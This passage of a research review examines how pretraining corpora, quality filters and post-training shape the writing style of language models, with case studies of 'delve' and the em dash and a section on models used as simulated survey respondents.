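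Mansour and Heckel then took three base models, each pretrained on a single corpus: RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with one token, drawn from those that begin passages in its corpus, and collected 8,192 passages from each. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the source of 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of original ones. Since it was trained on no generated text, it can't have learned to recognize the models themselves and must have relied on traces of their training data.

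The classifier's accuracy shows that traces of a dataset pass into a model's writing, but not where any one habit came from. The blank lines between sentences in DCLM-Baseline could account for much of the accuracy on that corpus, and the model might still use participial clauses at a different rate from its training text. A model that used a corpus's characteristic words twice as often as the corpus does would probably be easier to identify, so high accuracy doesn't rule out exaggeration either. A researcher still has to count participial clauses in both the training text and the model's writing.

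The single-token method seems to give a fair sample of what a base model has learned. Mansour and Heckel applied it to two models whose training mixtures are public, one with four sources and one with seven. Their classifiers assigned the generated text to sources in proportions close to those of the training mixtures, though they sometimes mistook other Common Crawl text for C4. The model trained on four sources produced almost no text resembling scientific papers or programming questions, neither of which was among its sources.

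The method fails with assistants because they reply to a single random token with something like an offer of help. So for the last step, the researcher has to use longer prompts for both models and accept that the prompt will influence the style.

### From base model to assistant

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) is the most careful comparison of human, base-model and assistant writing. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style. The models were the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The researchers then compared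 each model's text with the author's own second passage, using 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from Douglas Biber's work.

The assistants used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates on these features. The assistants and base models also differed in vocabulary. The Llama assistants used "palpable" around 50 times as often as people did, while the base models' most overused words were mainly names and other oddities. The larger models wrote in much the same style as the smaller ones.

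These results suggest that post-training is the main source of the difference between the Llama assistants and people. They are weaker evidence about filters. Reinhart and colleagues didn't count features in the training corpus, so collection and filtering could have changed a feature's rate in opposite directions and left the base model close to the human rate. Every prompt also contained 500 words by a person, so even a base model trained on a very uneven corpus could have taken its style from the prompt. If a filter had removed most blogs, for example, the model might still continue a blog convincingly but seldom write one unprompted.

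The study also has its own selection effect. The models sometimes refused to continue a text or gave an unusable answer, so only 8,290 of the 12,000 texts had usable continuations from all six. Texts that an assistant refuses to continue may well differ in style from the rest.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that post-training doesn't cause the style people associate with AI. The preprint covers 17 models, four of them trained for the study, and 24 probes, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and phrases such as "in conclusion". Mahapatra divides each probe's rate in a model's output by its rate in a sample of training text, then averages the 24 ratios. None of the four pairs of base model and assistant shows a statistically significant difference.

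| Pair | Base model's average ratio | Assistant's average ratio | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A thirteenfold rise that isn't significant suggests a very noisy measure, and the noise here comes from the probe for headers, the "#" signs that mark titles in plain text. The OLMo assistant's ratio for headers is about 2,097, which accounts for more than four fifths of its average. The ratio is so large because headers make up only 0.000042% of the Dolma sample used for the OLMo models. If that sample had about 30 million tokens, like the one from The Pile, it contained around 13 headers. In The Pile the rate is 0.034%, some 800 times as high, perhaps because The Pile includes computer code, where "#"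 often begins a comment. Against The Pile, the same assistant's ratio would be about 2.6.

The average falls in only one pair, Llama 3.1, and that fall also depends on a single probe, the phrase "delve into", which supplies about three fifths of the base model's average. Without that phrase, the assistant's average would be higher than the base model's, whatever the assistant's own rate of "delve into", because none of the assistant's ratios exceeds 87.5. The Mistral pair isn't properly matched either, since it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the assistant. Without correcting for these problems, the four pairs, averaged as ratios, show nearly a threefold rise from base model to assistant. They are too few and too noisy to be strong evidence that post-training has an effect, but they give no evidence that it has none.

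An average over probes can also stay the same when the style changes a lot. If a base model uses headers ten times too often and "robust" at the normal rate, and the assistant uses headers at the normal rate and "robust" ten times too often, their averages are equal. Reinhart and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each feature separately.

The studies also compare the models with different human writing.

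| | Reinhart and colleagues | Mahapatra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | First 500 words of a human text | One of 15 essay instructions, such as to discuss remote work |
| Human comparison | The next 500 words of the same text | A general sample of The Pile or Dolma |
| Features | 66 grammatical and rhetorical features | 24 words, phrases and symbols |
| What the test compares | Each feature, text by text | The average of all the ratios |

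Mahapatra compares essays with a general corpus that includes little essay writing, so even a person answering the same 15 prompts would probably show high ratios for "in conclusion". Mahapatra calls this context shift and notes that people mostly ask models for formal explanations, which have more headers and lists than most text. Once a model has written one bullet point, another becomes likely, which increases the counts further. Both effects can raise the ratios of a base model as well as an assistant.

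So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Reinhart and colleagues hold the genre fixed and find that assistants depart from human grammar while their base models mostly don't. Mahapatra lets the genre vary and finds large departures in both base models and assistants, but measures them too imprecisely to tell whether post-training adds to them. Context shift deserves attention as a rival explanation because part of what users take for an assistant's personal style is the style of explanatory essays. But it can't explain the results of Reinhart and colleagues, since the assistants they tested wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing a conversation.

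*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base models with post-trained ones and finds that post-training moves text away from the style of human corpora and toward text that detectors classify as AI-written. It traces part of this style to a pattern in the models' internal activity and tests the link by altering that activity.

### Following a feature through open models

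Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows that post-training changed something, but not at which stage. Post-training usually starts with example answers, then uses preferences between answers (preference optimization), then rewards. In fully open families such as OLMo, the model from each stage is public, so researchers can compare them.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They cut 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at fixed points, had each version continue them and compared the continuations with the real endings. Among other things, they measured how much the size of the shift in subject from one sentence to the next varies. It varies a good deal in human writing, because writers stay with a subject for a while and then jump. Compared with the human text, this variation was 8.0% lower in the base model's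 continuations, 15.1% lower after training on example answers and about 22% lower after preference optimization. It did not drop further after training on rewards.

More than a third of the loss was therefore present before post-training began. It may come from the contents of the corpus, the way the model learned or the sampling settings. Li and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't measure the corpus. The cause of the next part of the loss is also uncertain, because they gave the base model only the story but gave the later versions a chat template and an instruction. They warn that the change at the first post-training step therefore combines the effects of the training and the different prompt.

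Their results also show that a comparison between a model and human writers depends heavily on which writers are sampled. In the *New Yorker* stories, 41.0% of sentences expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict, compared with 26.5% in stories from writing workshops and 23.2% in stories from a website where anyone can publish. A model that expressed such emotions in a quarter of its sentences would seem much less emotional than the magazine stories but slightly more emotional than the website stories.

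*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured how predictable models' stories become during training, using a base model from another family to score them. Stories by Zephyr, an open assistant, were 24.9% less surprising per token after training on example answers and 24.0% less after preference optimization. For OLMo-2, the drop was 9.2% after the first stage and 7.7% at the end. In both families, nearly all of the change appeared after training on example answers, and later stages did not add to it. Li and colleagues found a more gradual change, but they measured a different property, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used only ten prompts. The way assistants write may not come from any single stage.

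The closest thing to a full five-point comparison is a study of dialect by Nayeem and Rafiei, who measured the share of American forms in six pretraining corpora, 21 post-training datasets and the text that models write.

| Text | American share of spellings | American share of word choices |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of books | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
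| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |

In the post-training data, 76.2% of the forms counted were American, close to the American share of spellings in the web corpora. The figure ranged from 65.3% in one set of instructions to 89.7% in another, and preference and safety data were more American than average. American forms were easier than British ones for all ten models tested to predict in otherwise identical sentences, even when both took the same number of tokens. When people asked for English without naming a variety, the output was mostly American English. Asking for British English reduced the American forms but didn't always remove them.

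The models probably learned American English from a mostly American corpus and mostly kept it through post-training. Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison can't show whether the corpus is mostly American because of who wrote the text or because of how it was filtered, since it has no figures for the unfiltered crawl and no reference sample of, say, everyone who writes English online. C4 and RefinedWeb went through different filters and differ by only about two points, so those filters probably had little effect on spelling. But both corpora come from the same archive and passed a check for English, and a bias in the archive or the check would affect both equally.

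Some open model families allow finer comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all descended from one base model. Six went straight from pretraining to training on rewards, without any example answers or preference pairs. If a habit appears in the ordinary assistant but in none of these six, training on rewards alone is probably not the source. However, the ordinary assistant's training on example answers started from a version that had already been trained on about 2.3 million chains of reasoning written by two other models, so a habit it shares with those models may come from them.

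### Changing one cause at a time

Following a habit through the stages shows when it changed. To test whether a particular filter caused the change, a researcher would train two base models that differ only in that filter. Both would have the same design and the same number of training tokens, so that the stricter filter doesn't also mean less text. She would train each model several times with different random seeds, because results vary between runs even on the same text, and then give them all the same post-training. If the assistants built on the filtered corpus use participial clauses more often than the others, the filter is responsible, and the size of the difference shows how much of its effect survives post-training.

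Mansour and Heckel come close to this design by training seven small models on different corpora, but those corpora differ in their extraction tools, crawl dates and deduplication as well as their filters. Training a large model twice is too expensive for most researchers. Small models may be good enough for studying common features of style, but their habits may not match a large model's.

Exchanging post-training data takes less compute. The researcher trains each of two base models separately on two sets of post-training data, which produces four models. The following rates of the clause per thousand words are invented.

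| | Post-training data X | Post-training data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 9 | 4 |
| Base model B | 8 | 3 |

Changing the data makes a difference of five clauses and changing the base model a difference of one, so this habit comes mainly from the data. If the differences were reversed, she would look for the source in pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They chose two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose assistant versions had opposite tendencies on some biases, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

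The models resembled each other more if they shared a base model than if they shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are more like each other than like outsiders. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The ranking was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two shared datasets. But 0.104 is a low score, so even models with the same base differed a good deal.

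Parts of the design favored this result. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model fixed, and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could limit how far the instruction data moves a model, although the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had undergone full training. The exchanged data included no preferences or rewards. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as corpus, so "pretraining" here includes much more than the choice of text.

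Cognitive biases are also different from style. Reinhart and colleagues found large stylistic differences between base and assistant versions of the same model, which would be surprising if instruction data affected grammar as little as it seems to affect these biases. The exchange design would be a very good way to test where a model's use of the participial clause comes from, but the result for biases can't replace that experiment.

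A small experiment by Mansour and Heckel suggests that post-training data can easily change a model's style. A small classifier could tell the answers of Qwen 2.5, an assistant from Alibaba, from those of GPT-4o 97.4% of the time. After they trained Qwen on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, accuracy on new questions fell to 79.8%. They suspect that something similar happened with DeepSeek-V3. The classifier did no better than chance at telling its answers from GPT-4o's on one popular set of questions, but did much better on two other sets. This is consistent with DeepSeek-V3 having learned from GPT-4o's answers to the first set. If it did, some of its habits would come from another company's post-training rather than from its own base model or the web text behind it.

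## The cases of "delve" and the em dash

Many readers treat the word "delve" and the em dash (the long dash that sets off part of a sentence) as signs of AI writing. People have proposed several explanations for each. To choose between them, a researcher would need to count how often each appears at all five points from human writing to the assistant's output. The best-known studies provide the following counts.

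| Where to count | "Delve" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | Abstracts, news, Wikipedia | Eight essays; medical preprints, measured differently |
| Unfiltered crawl | None | None |
| Filtered corpus | None | None |
| Base model's output | A handful of uses | Four dashes |
| Assistant's output | About 10,000 abstracts | Essays by twelve models |

### How "delve" became a puzzle

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that scientists had started to use more because of language models. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that were more common in 2024 than in 2020. About 7,300 had risen significantly, many for obvious reasons ("omicron", for example). Starting with the largest increases, they collected 50 words whose rise had no such explanation.

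Juzek and Ward then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept a word on the list only if it was significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Mash" dropped out at this step, although its use in PubMed had risen tenfold. The 21 remaining words, which they call focal words, include "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores". Of these, "delves" rose most steeply, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

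ChatGPT might have been repeating its training text. OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward counted the focal words in four other collections. Here are their combined figures for "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving".

| Text | Uses per million words |
|---|---|
| Abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 | 218 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4o mini | 42 |
| arXiv abstracts | 8.3 |
| News and transcripts | 4.4 |
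| Wikipedia articles and discussions | 2.7 |
| PubMed abstracts, all years | 1.7 |

Juzek and Ward found no evidence that training data causes the overuse, but they still suspect that it plays a part. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites their result as showing that training data does not explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward's study can't show that, because none of the four collections is a filtered pretraining corpus, and nobody measured what the filters did to "delve".

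A filter that keeps a share R of all words can multiply the rate of any one word by at most 1/R, and only if it keeps every use of that word. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens, so it could multiply a word's rate by at most 11.5. If "delve" is as common on the web as in the news collection, that would bring it to about 51 uses per million, far below ChatGPT's 218. DCLM-Baseline kept about one token in 63, so its filters could raise the rate to about 280, but only by keeping every page that contains the word. Filtering alone therefore probably can't explain ChatGPT's rate, though it could have doubled or tripled the word's rate before post-training.

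The difference between the two OpenAI models also suggests that post-training matters. GPT-4o mini used "delve" and its other forms a fifth as often as ChatGPT-3.5, but "underscores" 17 times as often. Web text probably didn't change that much between the two models. OpenAI could have changed its post-training data, although Juzek and Ward also gave the two models slightly different prompts.

### Looking for the cause in post-training

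Juzek and Ward could not examine a base version of ChatGPT, so they used Meta's Llama 2, which has a public base version and a chat version. They measured each version's average entropy per word on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it assigns nearly all of it to one.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
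|---|---|---|
| By people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| By ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model was about equally uncertain about both kinds of abstract. The chat model was more certain about both, especially ChatGPT's, apparently because of something in Llama's post-training. These are averages over whole abstracts, so the cause could be sentence structure or any other feature, and the chat model might give "delve" no higher a probability than the base model does. Llama 3 showed the same reversal, but its chat version was barely more certain about ChatGPT's abstracts than about human ones (1.165 against 1.174).

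To find out whether human raters could be responsible, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper. ChatGPT had written both, one with at least three focal words and the other with none. The 607 usable ratings slightly favored the version without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). Raters were significantly less likely to choose an abstract if its first sentence contained "delve".

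Juzek and Ward consider the experiment inconclusive, for good reasons. By 2024 some participants had probably heard that "delve" was a sign of AI. The people who rated answers for the first ChatGPT could not have known this. ChatGPT also had to use the chosen words whether or not they suited the paper, which probably made those abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward improved on both points in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. The assistant used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words and the base model 4.3 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 51.4 and 0.6. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in the assistant's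 text than in the real second halves.

This is good evidence that much of the overuse in Llama's scientific writing appears after pretraining. The most extreme ratios are unreliable because the base model used those words only once or twice, which is probably why "radar" and "theanine" are among the twenty largest increases.

Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to learning from human feedback, meaning training on people's preferences between answers. But Llama's assistant had also learned from example answers, which could have had the same effect. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that example answers cause overuse, though a study of another habit gives some reason to think they can. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a human reference sample.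 In open models, both training on example answers and preference optimization tended to make it more common.

For a new test of raters' preferences, Juzek and Ward had the Llama assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without telling it which words to use. They chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the words the assistant favored and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, 90% of them from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

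Juzek and Ward's main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%. They report this result as highly significant because their test compares the estimate with zero, but participants with no preference would score 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether participants had a preference.

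If the preference is real, it could matter despite its size. In the standard theory of preference optimization, training multiplies the odds that a model writes version A rather than version B by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the share of raters who prefer A, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With p = 0.524 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise 2.6 times. With β = 0.03 they rise about 25 times. These are the odds for whole abstracts containing many favored words, so the rate of a single word need not rise as much.

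The experiment also provides no direct evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained one of the original 21 focal words to avoid the backlash they had seen before. There were still signs of a new backlash, this time against "nuanced". In most pairs, participants chose the version with more favored words 54.5% of the time, but they chose it only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

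### Did "delve" come from Nigerian English?

In 2024 Alex Hern suggested another explanation in *The Guardian*, that African raters had passed "delve" on to ChatGPT through the examples they provided. He wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in English from England or the United States. This explanation needs evidence that the convention exists in Nigerian business English and that it reached the model.

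The evidence for the convention is weak. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which the focal words were especially common. That check could easily have missed a difference, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. A word used three times per million would appear about three times in each.

*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) used NOW, a much larger corpus of online news. "Delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This removes much of the reason for singling out Nigeria, though it doesn't strictly refute Hern, who compared Nigeria only with England and the United States and wrote about business English rather than news.

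Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tried to test whether Nigerian raters had influenced a model. Scale AI, which supplies human raters and labellers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi therefore assumed that Nigerians had helped train the Llama 2 assistant but not the Llama 3.1 assistant, and counted the two-word sequences containing "delve".

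| Text | Sequences with "delve" | Per million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 assistant | 7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 12 | 49.2 |

If Nigerian raters were the main cause, the Llama 3.1 assistant should have used "delve" much less than its predecessor. It used the word more often than its predecessor did, and six times as often as its own base model. Chooi considers the counts too small to settle the question, and the number of separate uses is even smaller, since one use usually belongs to two sequences. Meta's use of Scale AI's Nigerian workers for Llama 2 is also only inferred. Still, the counts suggest that "delve" became more common after pretraining in both model families, with or without Nigerian raters.

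Chooi did find that the Llama 2 assistant's overall style had moved toward Nigerian English, while the Llama 3.1 assistant's had moved slightly away. For example, the Llama 2 assistant wrote "it is" where Americans often write "it's". But the Nigerian corpus contained only written text, while the word pairs typical of the American corpus include conversational phrases such as "do you" and "and then", so a model that became more formal for any reason would seem to move toward Nigerian English.

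Raters could also have spread "delve" without using it much themselves. Juzek and Ward suggest that people judging unfamiliar text quickly may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, raters anywhere might have rewarded "delve".

### The markdown explanation of the em dash

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that language models' use of the em dash comes from markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which a hash sign marks a heading and a hyphen marks an item in a list. Sites such as GitHub use markdown heavily, and their text is common in training corpora. On this account, models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes. When someone asks for ordinary prose, headings and lists disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also normal punctuation. Post-training makes the habit stronger or weaker.

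Freeburg asked twelve assistants for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write prose without markdown. The table shows em dashes per thousand words for some of the assistants.

| Writer | No restrictions | No markdown allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
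| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Authors of eight published essays | 3.23 | |

In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per thousand words when the prompt forbade them. Assistants differ widely, and two of the twelve used none, so anyone who writes that "AI" overuses the em dash should say which model.

Whether people use fewer em dashes is much less clear. The human figure comes from eight essays, whose rates ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so one of the writers used the dash more than GPT-4.1 did. Freeburg acknowledges that any claim of overuse has to specify the genre and author.

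The case for markdown depends mostly on one base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per thousand), and its assistant version used none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a tendency learned from the training text. But if the two versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text by chance about one time in twenty. The base model's rate is also less than a sixth of the average in the human essays, so it shows no sign of overuse.

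In Freeburg's figures for twelve assistants, those that used more markdown also tended to use more em dashes (a correlation of about 0.57). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly or completely stopped using em dashes when told to avoid markdown, although the instruction didn't mention dashes. Em dashes and markdown therefore seem to be connected in these models. The cause could be training text full of markdown, but it could equally be raters or example answers that favored both.

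The account is also hard to refute. Freeburg concludes that post-training strengthened the tendency if a model uses many em dashes, and suppressed it if the model uses none. Freeburg admits the difficulty and suggests testing models trained on text with very little markdown. Counting markdown and em dashes in a real training corpus would also help, but the study includes no such count.

### Older books, edited prose and raters' preferences

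Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* (2025), attributes the em dashes to old books in the training data. By his account, GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, and AI companies started scanning printed books for training between the two releases. According to court filings, Anthropic began scanning in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He thinks the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones used earlier, and he cites a study which found that dash use peaked around 1860.

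The study's numbers make this unlikely to be the full explanation. At the peak, writers used about 3.5 dashes per thousand words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. Even a model trained entirely on text from 1860 should use only about 3.5, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Goedecke himself wonders why models would copy the punctuation of old books but not the rest of their style. The timing isn't conclusive either, since OpenAI could have changed its post-training in the same period.

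Quality filters are another possible explanation, since they tend to favor edited prose, and professional editors may use more em dashes than people who write forum posts. This is a guess, but a researcher could easily check it without training a model by counting em dashes, genre by genre, in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which are both public.

The last explanation is that people like em dashes. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast host that his team had added more because users liked them, and that there were now too many. He is in a position to know, and the explanation fits the drop from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. But we can't tell from his remark what the team changed or how many em dashes the base model used before.

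Goedecke looked for a regional convention behind raters' preferences. In a collection of Nigerian English, he found 0.22 em dashes per thousand words, less than a tenth of the general rate. This is evidence against a Nigerian origin, if the collection preserved em dashes.

All four explanations could be partly true, but they predict changes at different points.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
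|---|---|---|
| Markdown in the training text | Base models trained on more markdown use more em dashes in prose | Two base models that differ only in their share of markdown |
| Older books | Em dashes are common in the book part of the corpus, and adding old books raises the base model's rate | Counts by publication date, and base models trained with and without old books |
| Quality filters | Kept pages have more em dashes than rejected pages of the same genre | Counts before and after the filter |
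| Raters' preferences | The rate rises during preference training, and preferred answers contain more em dashes | Counts after each training stage and in preferred and rejected answers |

On present evidence, raters' preferences or some other part of post-training seem the most likely main cause of the high rates in OpenAI's older models. If one of the three explanations based on training text were correct, a base model would already use the em dash often, and the only base model measured did not. But that was one small Llama model, which is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, and the default sampling settings may have made it use a rare character even less.

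Peng and colleagues show how to test the last explanation in more detail. They took answers containing "not X, but Y", changed the order to "Y, not X", and scored both versions with five reward models. A reward model predicts which answers raters would prefer and is used to guide post-training. Where the contrast was unnecessary, three of the five models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. One scored the reordered version higher more often. Researchers could test em dashes the same way, by replacing them with commas or parentheses and leaving the words unchanged.

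Researchers should check that em dashes survived processing before counting them in any corpus. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) found none in PubMed, because the database converts typographic punctuation to simpler characters. A separate check found that PubMed preserved such punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. Someone unaware of this could conclude that medical researchers never use em dashes. The blogging site Medium, by contrast, turns two hyphens into an em dash, so the same keystrokes count as an em dash there but not in a plain-text forum.

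### When people write with a model's help

Czuma instead used medRxiv, a site where health researchers post papers before peer review, because its files preserve the em dash. He recorded whether the Discussion section of each of 69,632 papers contained an em dash.

| Year | Discussions with an em dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |

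The share rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 11.58% afterward, but nearly all of the increase came after 2023. Czuma had preregistered his plan, including two tests that could have undermined the result. Splitting the period before the release in mid-2021 showed no meaningful change, so em dashes were not already becoming more common. In acknowledgments, which authors have less reason to polish with a model, the share rose only from 0.22% to 0.46%. If new software at medRxiv had been inserting em dashes, the rise there should have been larger.

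Czuma does not claim that language models caused the rise, though they are the most plausible explanation. In 2025, 32.1% of the papers that declared help from AI had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the others. The same change may be happening outside science, since *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes became more common in press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025.

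These papers also show how much the baseline depends on genre. Freeburg's essays average 3.23 em dashes per thousand words, and at that rate a 1,000-word text would almost always contain one. Before ChatGPT, only about one Discussion in 24 contained any.

The choice of year matters too. Suppose that 60% of the Discussion sections an assistant writes contain an em dash. The assistant would seem to overuse the mark by a factor of 15 compared with papers from 2022, but by a factor of only three compared with papers from 2025. Assistants can also lower a human baseline. According to Goedecke, people who like em dashes have stopped using them for fear of sounding like a machine.

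A baseline that works for one habit may be too late for another. Judged by em dashes alone, medRxiv papers from 2023 look almost unchanged. But in the news corpus that Ugwuanyi used, "delve into" had already risen to 4.68 uses per million words that year, from no more than 1.69 in any of the previous five years.

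## Language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and annotators

Some researchers use a language model as a simulated respondent, treating its text as evidence about people. They describe a person, such as a 70-year-old widow in rural Ohio, and ask the model to answer a survey question as she would, write a post in her voice or judge whether a comment is offensive. If a filter removed much of what rural widows wrote from the training corpus, the gap could distort a published finding about their opinions.

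Simulated respondents appeal to pollsters because real ones are hard to reach. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts, and reports that Gallup has begun to research the technique. (Verasight is itself a survey firm, with a commercial interest in how well this works.)

### The first silicon samples

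In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) created a short first-person backstory for each of several thousand participants in US surveys, with details such as politics, race, sex and age. GPT-3 then continued each backstory with an answer. They call the result a silicon sample.

The backstories deal with one kind of selection. Internet users aren't a cross-section of voters, so a model's default answers reflect the wrong mix of people. Let P(V | B) be the probability that a person with background B supports a policy, and P(B) the share of people with that background. Overall support is then

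P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. A silicon sample takes P(V | B) from the model and P(B) from a representative survey. Suppose half of the voters are urban and half rural, and 60% of urban voters and 40% of rural voters support the policy, so true support is 50%. If urban people wrote 80% of the training text, the model's default answer might be 56%. With half of the backstories rural, the estimate returns to 50%. As Argyle and colleagues point out, this works only if the model already has P(V | B) right.

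In one test, 2,873 people judged 7,675 lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 did well, but the test was easy because stereotypes of the two parties are common on the web and a four-word list leaves little room to be too long or too formal.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, nine models and 60 groups of Americans. They scored the match between a model's answers and a group's from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses. If everyone in a group picks the top step of a four-step scale, a model that always picks the next step down scores 0.67, and one that always picks the bottom step scores 0. By this measure,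 the models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well (0.772 and 0.768). A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, especially conservatives (0.661 and 0.711). Its answers could also be nearly unanimous, with more than 99% approving of Joe Biden.

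According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, both overall and within subgroups. Later work mostly agrees, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls it a consistent finding that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups.

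### Averages, spread and combinations of answers

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers should keep pursuing simulation. They think the known problems, including too little diversity and a tendency to please the user, are tractable, and that simulation is already good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas.

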